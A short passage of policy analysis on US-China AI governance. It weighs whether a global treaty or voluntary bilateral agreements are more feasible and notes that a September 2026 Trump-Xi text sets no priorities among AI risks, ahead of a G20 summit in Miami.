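Xi speaks more warmly of common rules, but China has held back from the multilateral texts on military and nuclear AI, so it may want global rules mainly for civilian uses. Washington would therefore resist a proposal for a global treaty at once, and Beijing might resist when drafting began.

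That leaves voluntary agreements between the two countries, the form both have accepted so far. This is a reason to start with such agreements, but not a reason to start with any particular subject. The September text, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), contains no ranking of the dangers and no decision about which to address first. The leaders' next chance to decide is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce will limit the time for AI.
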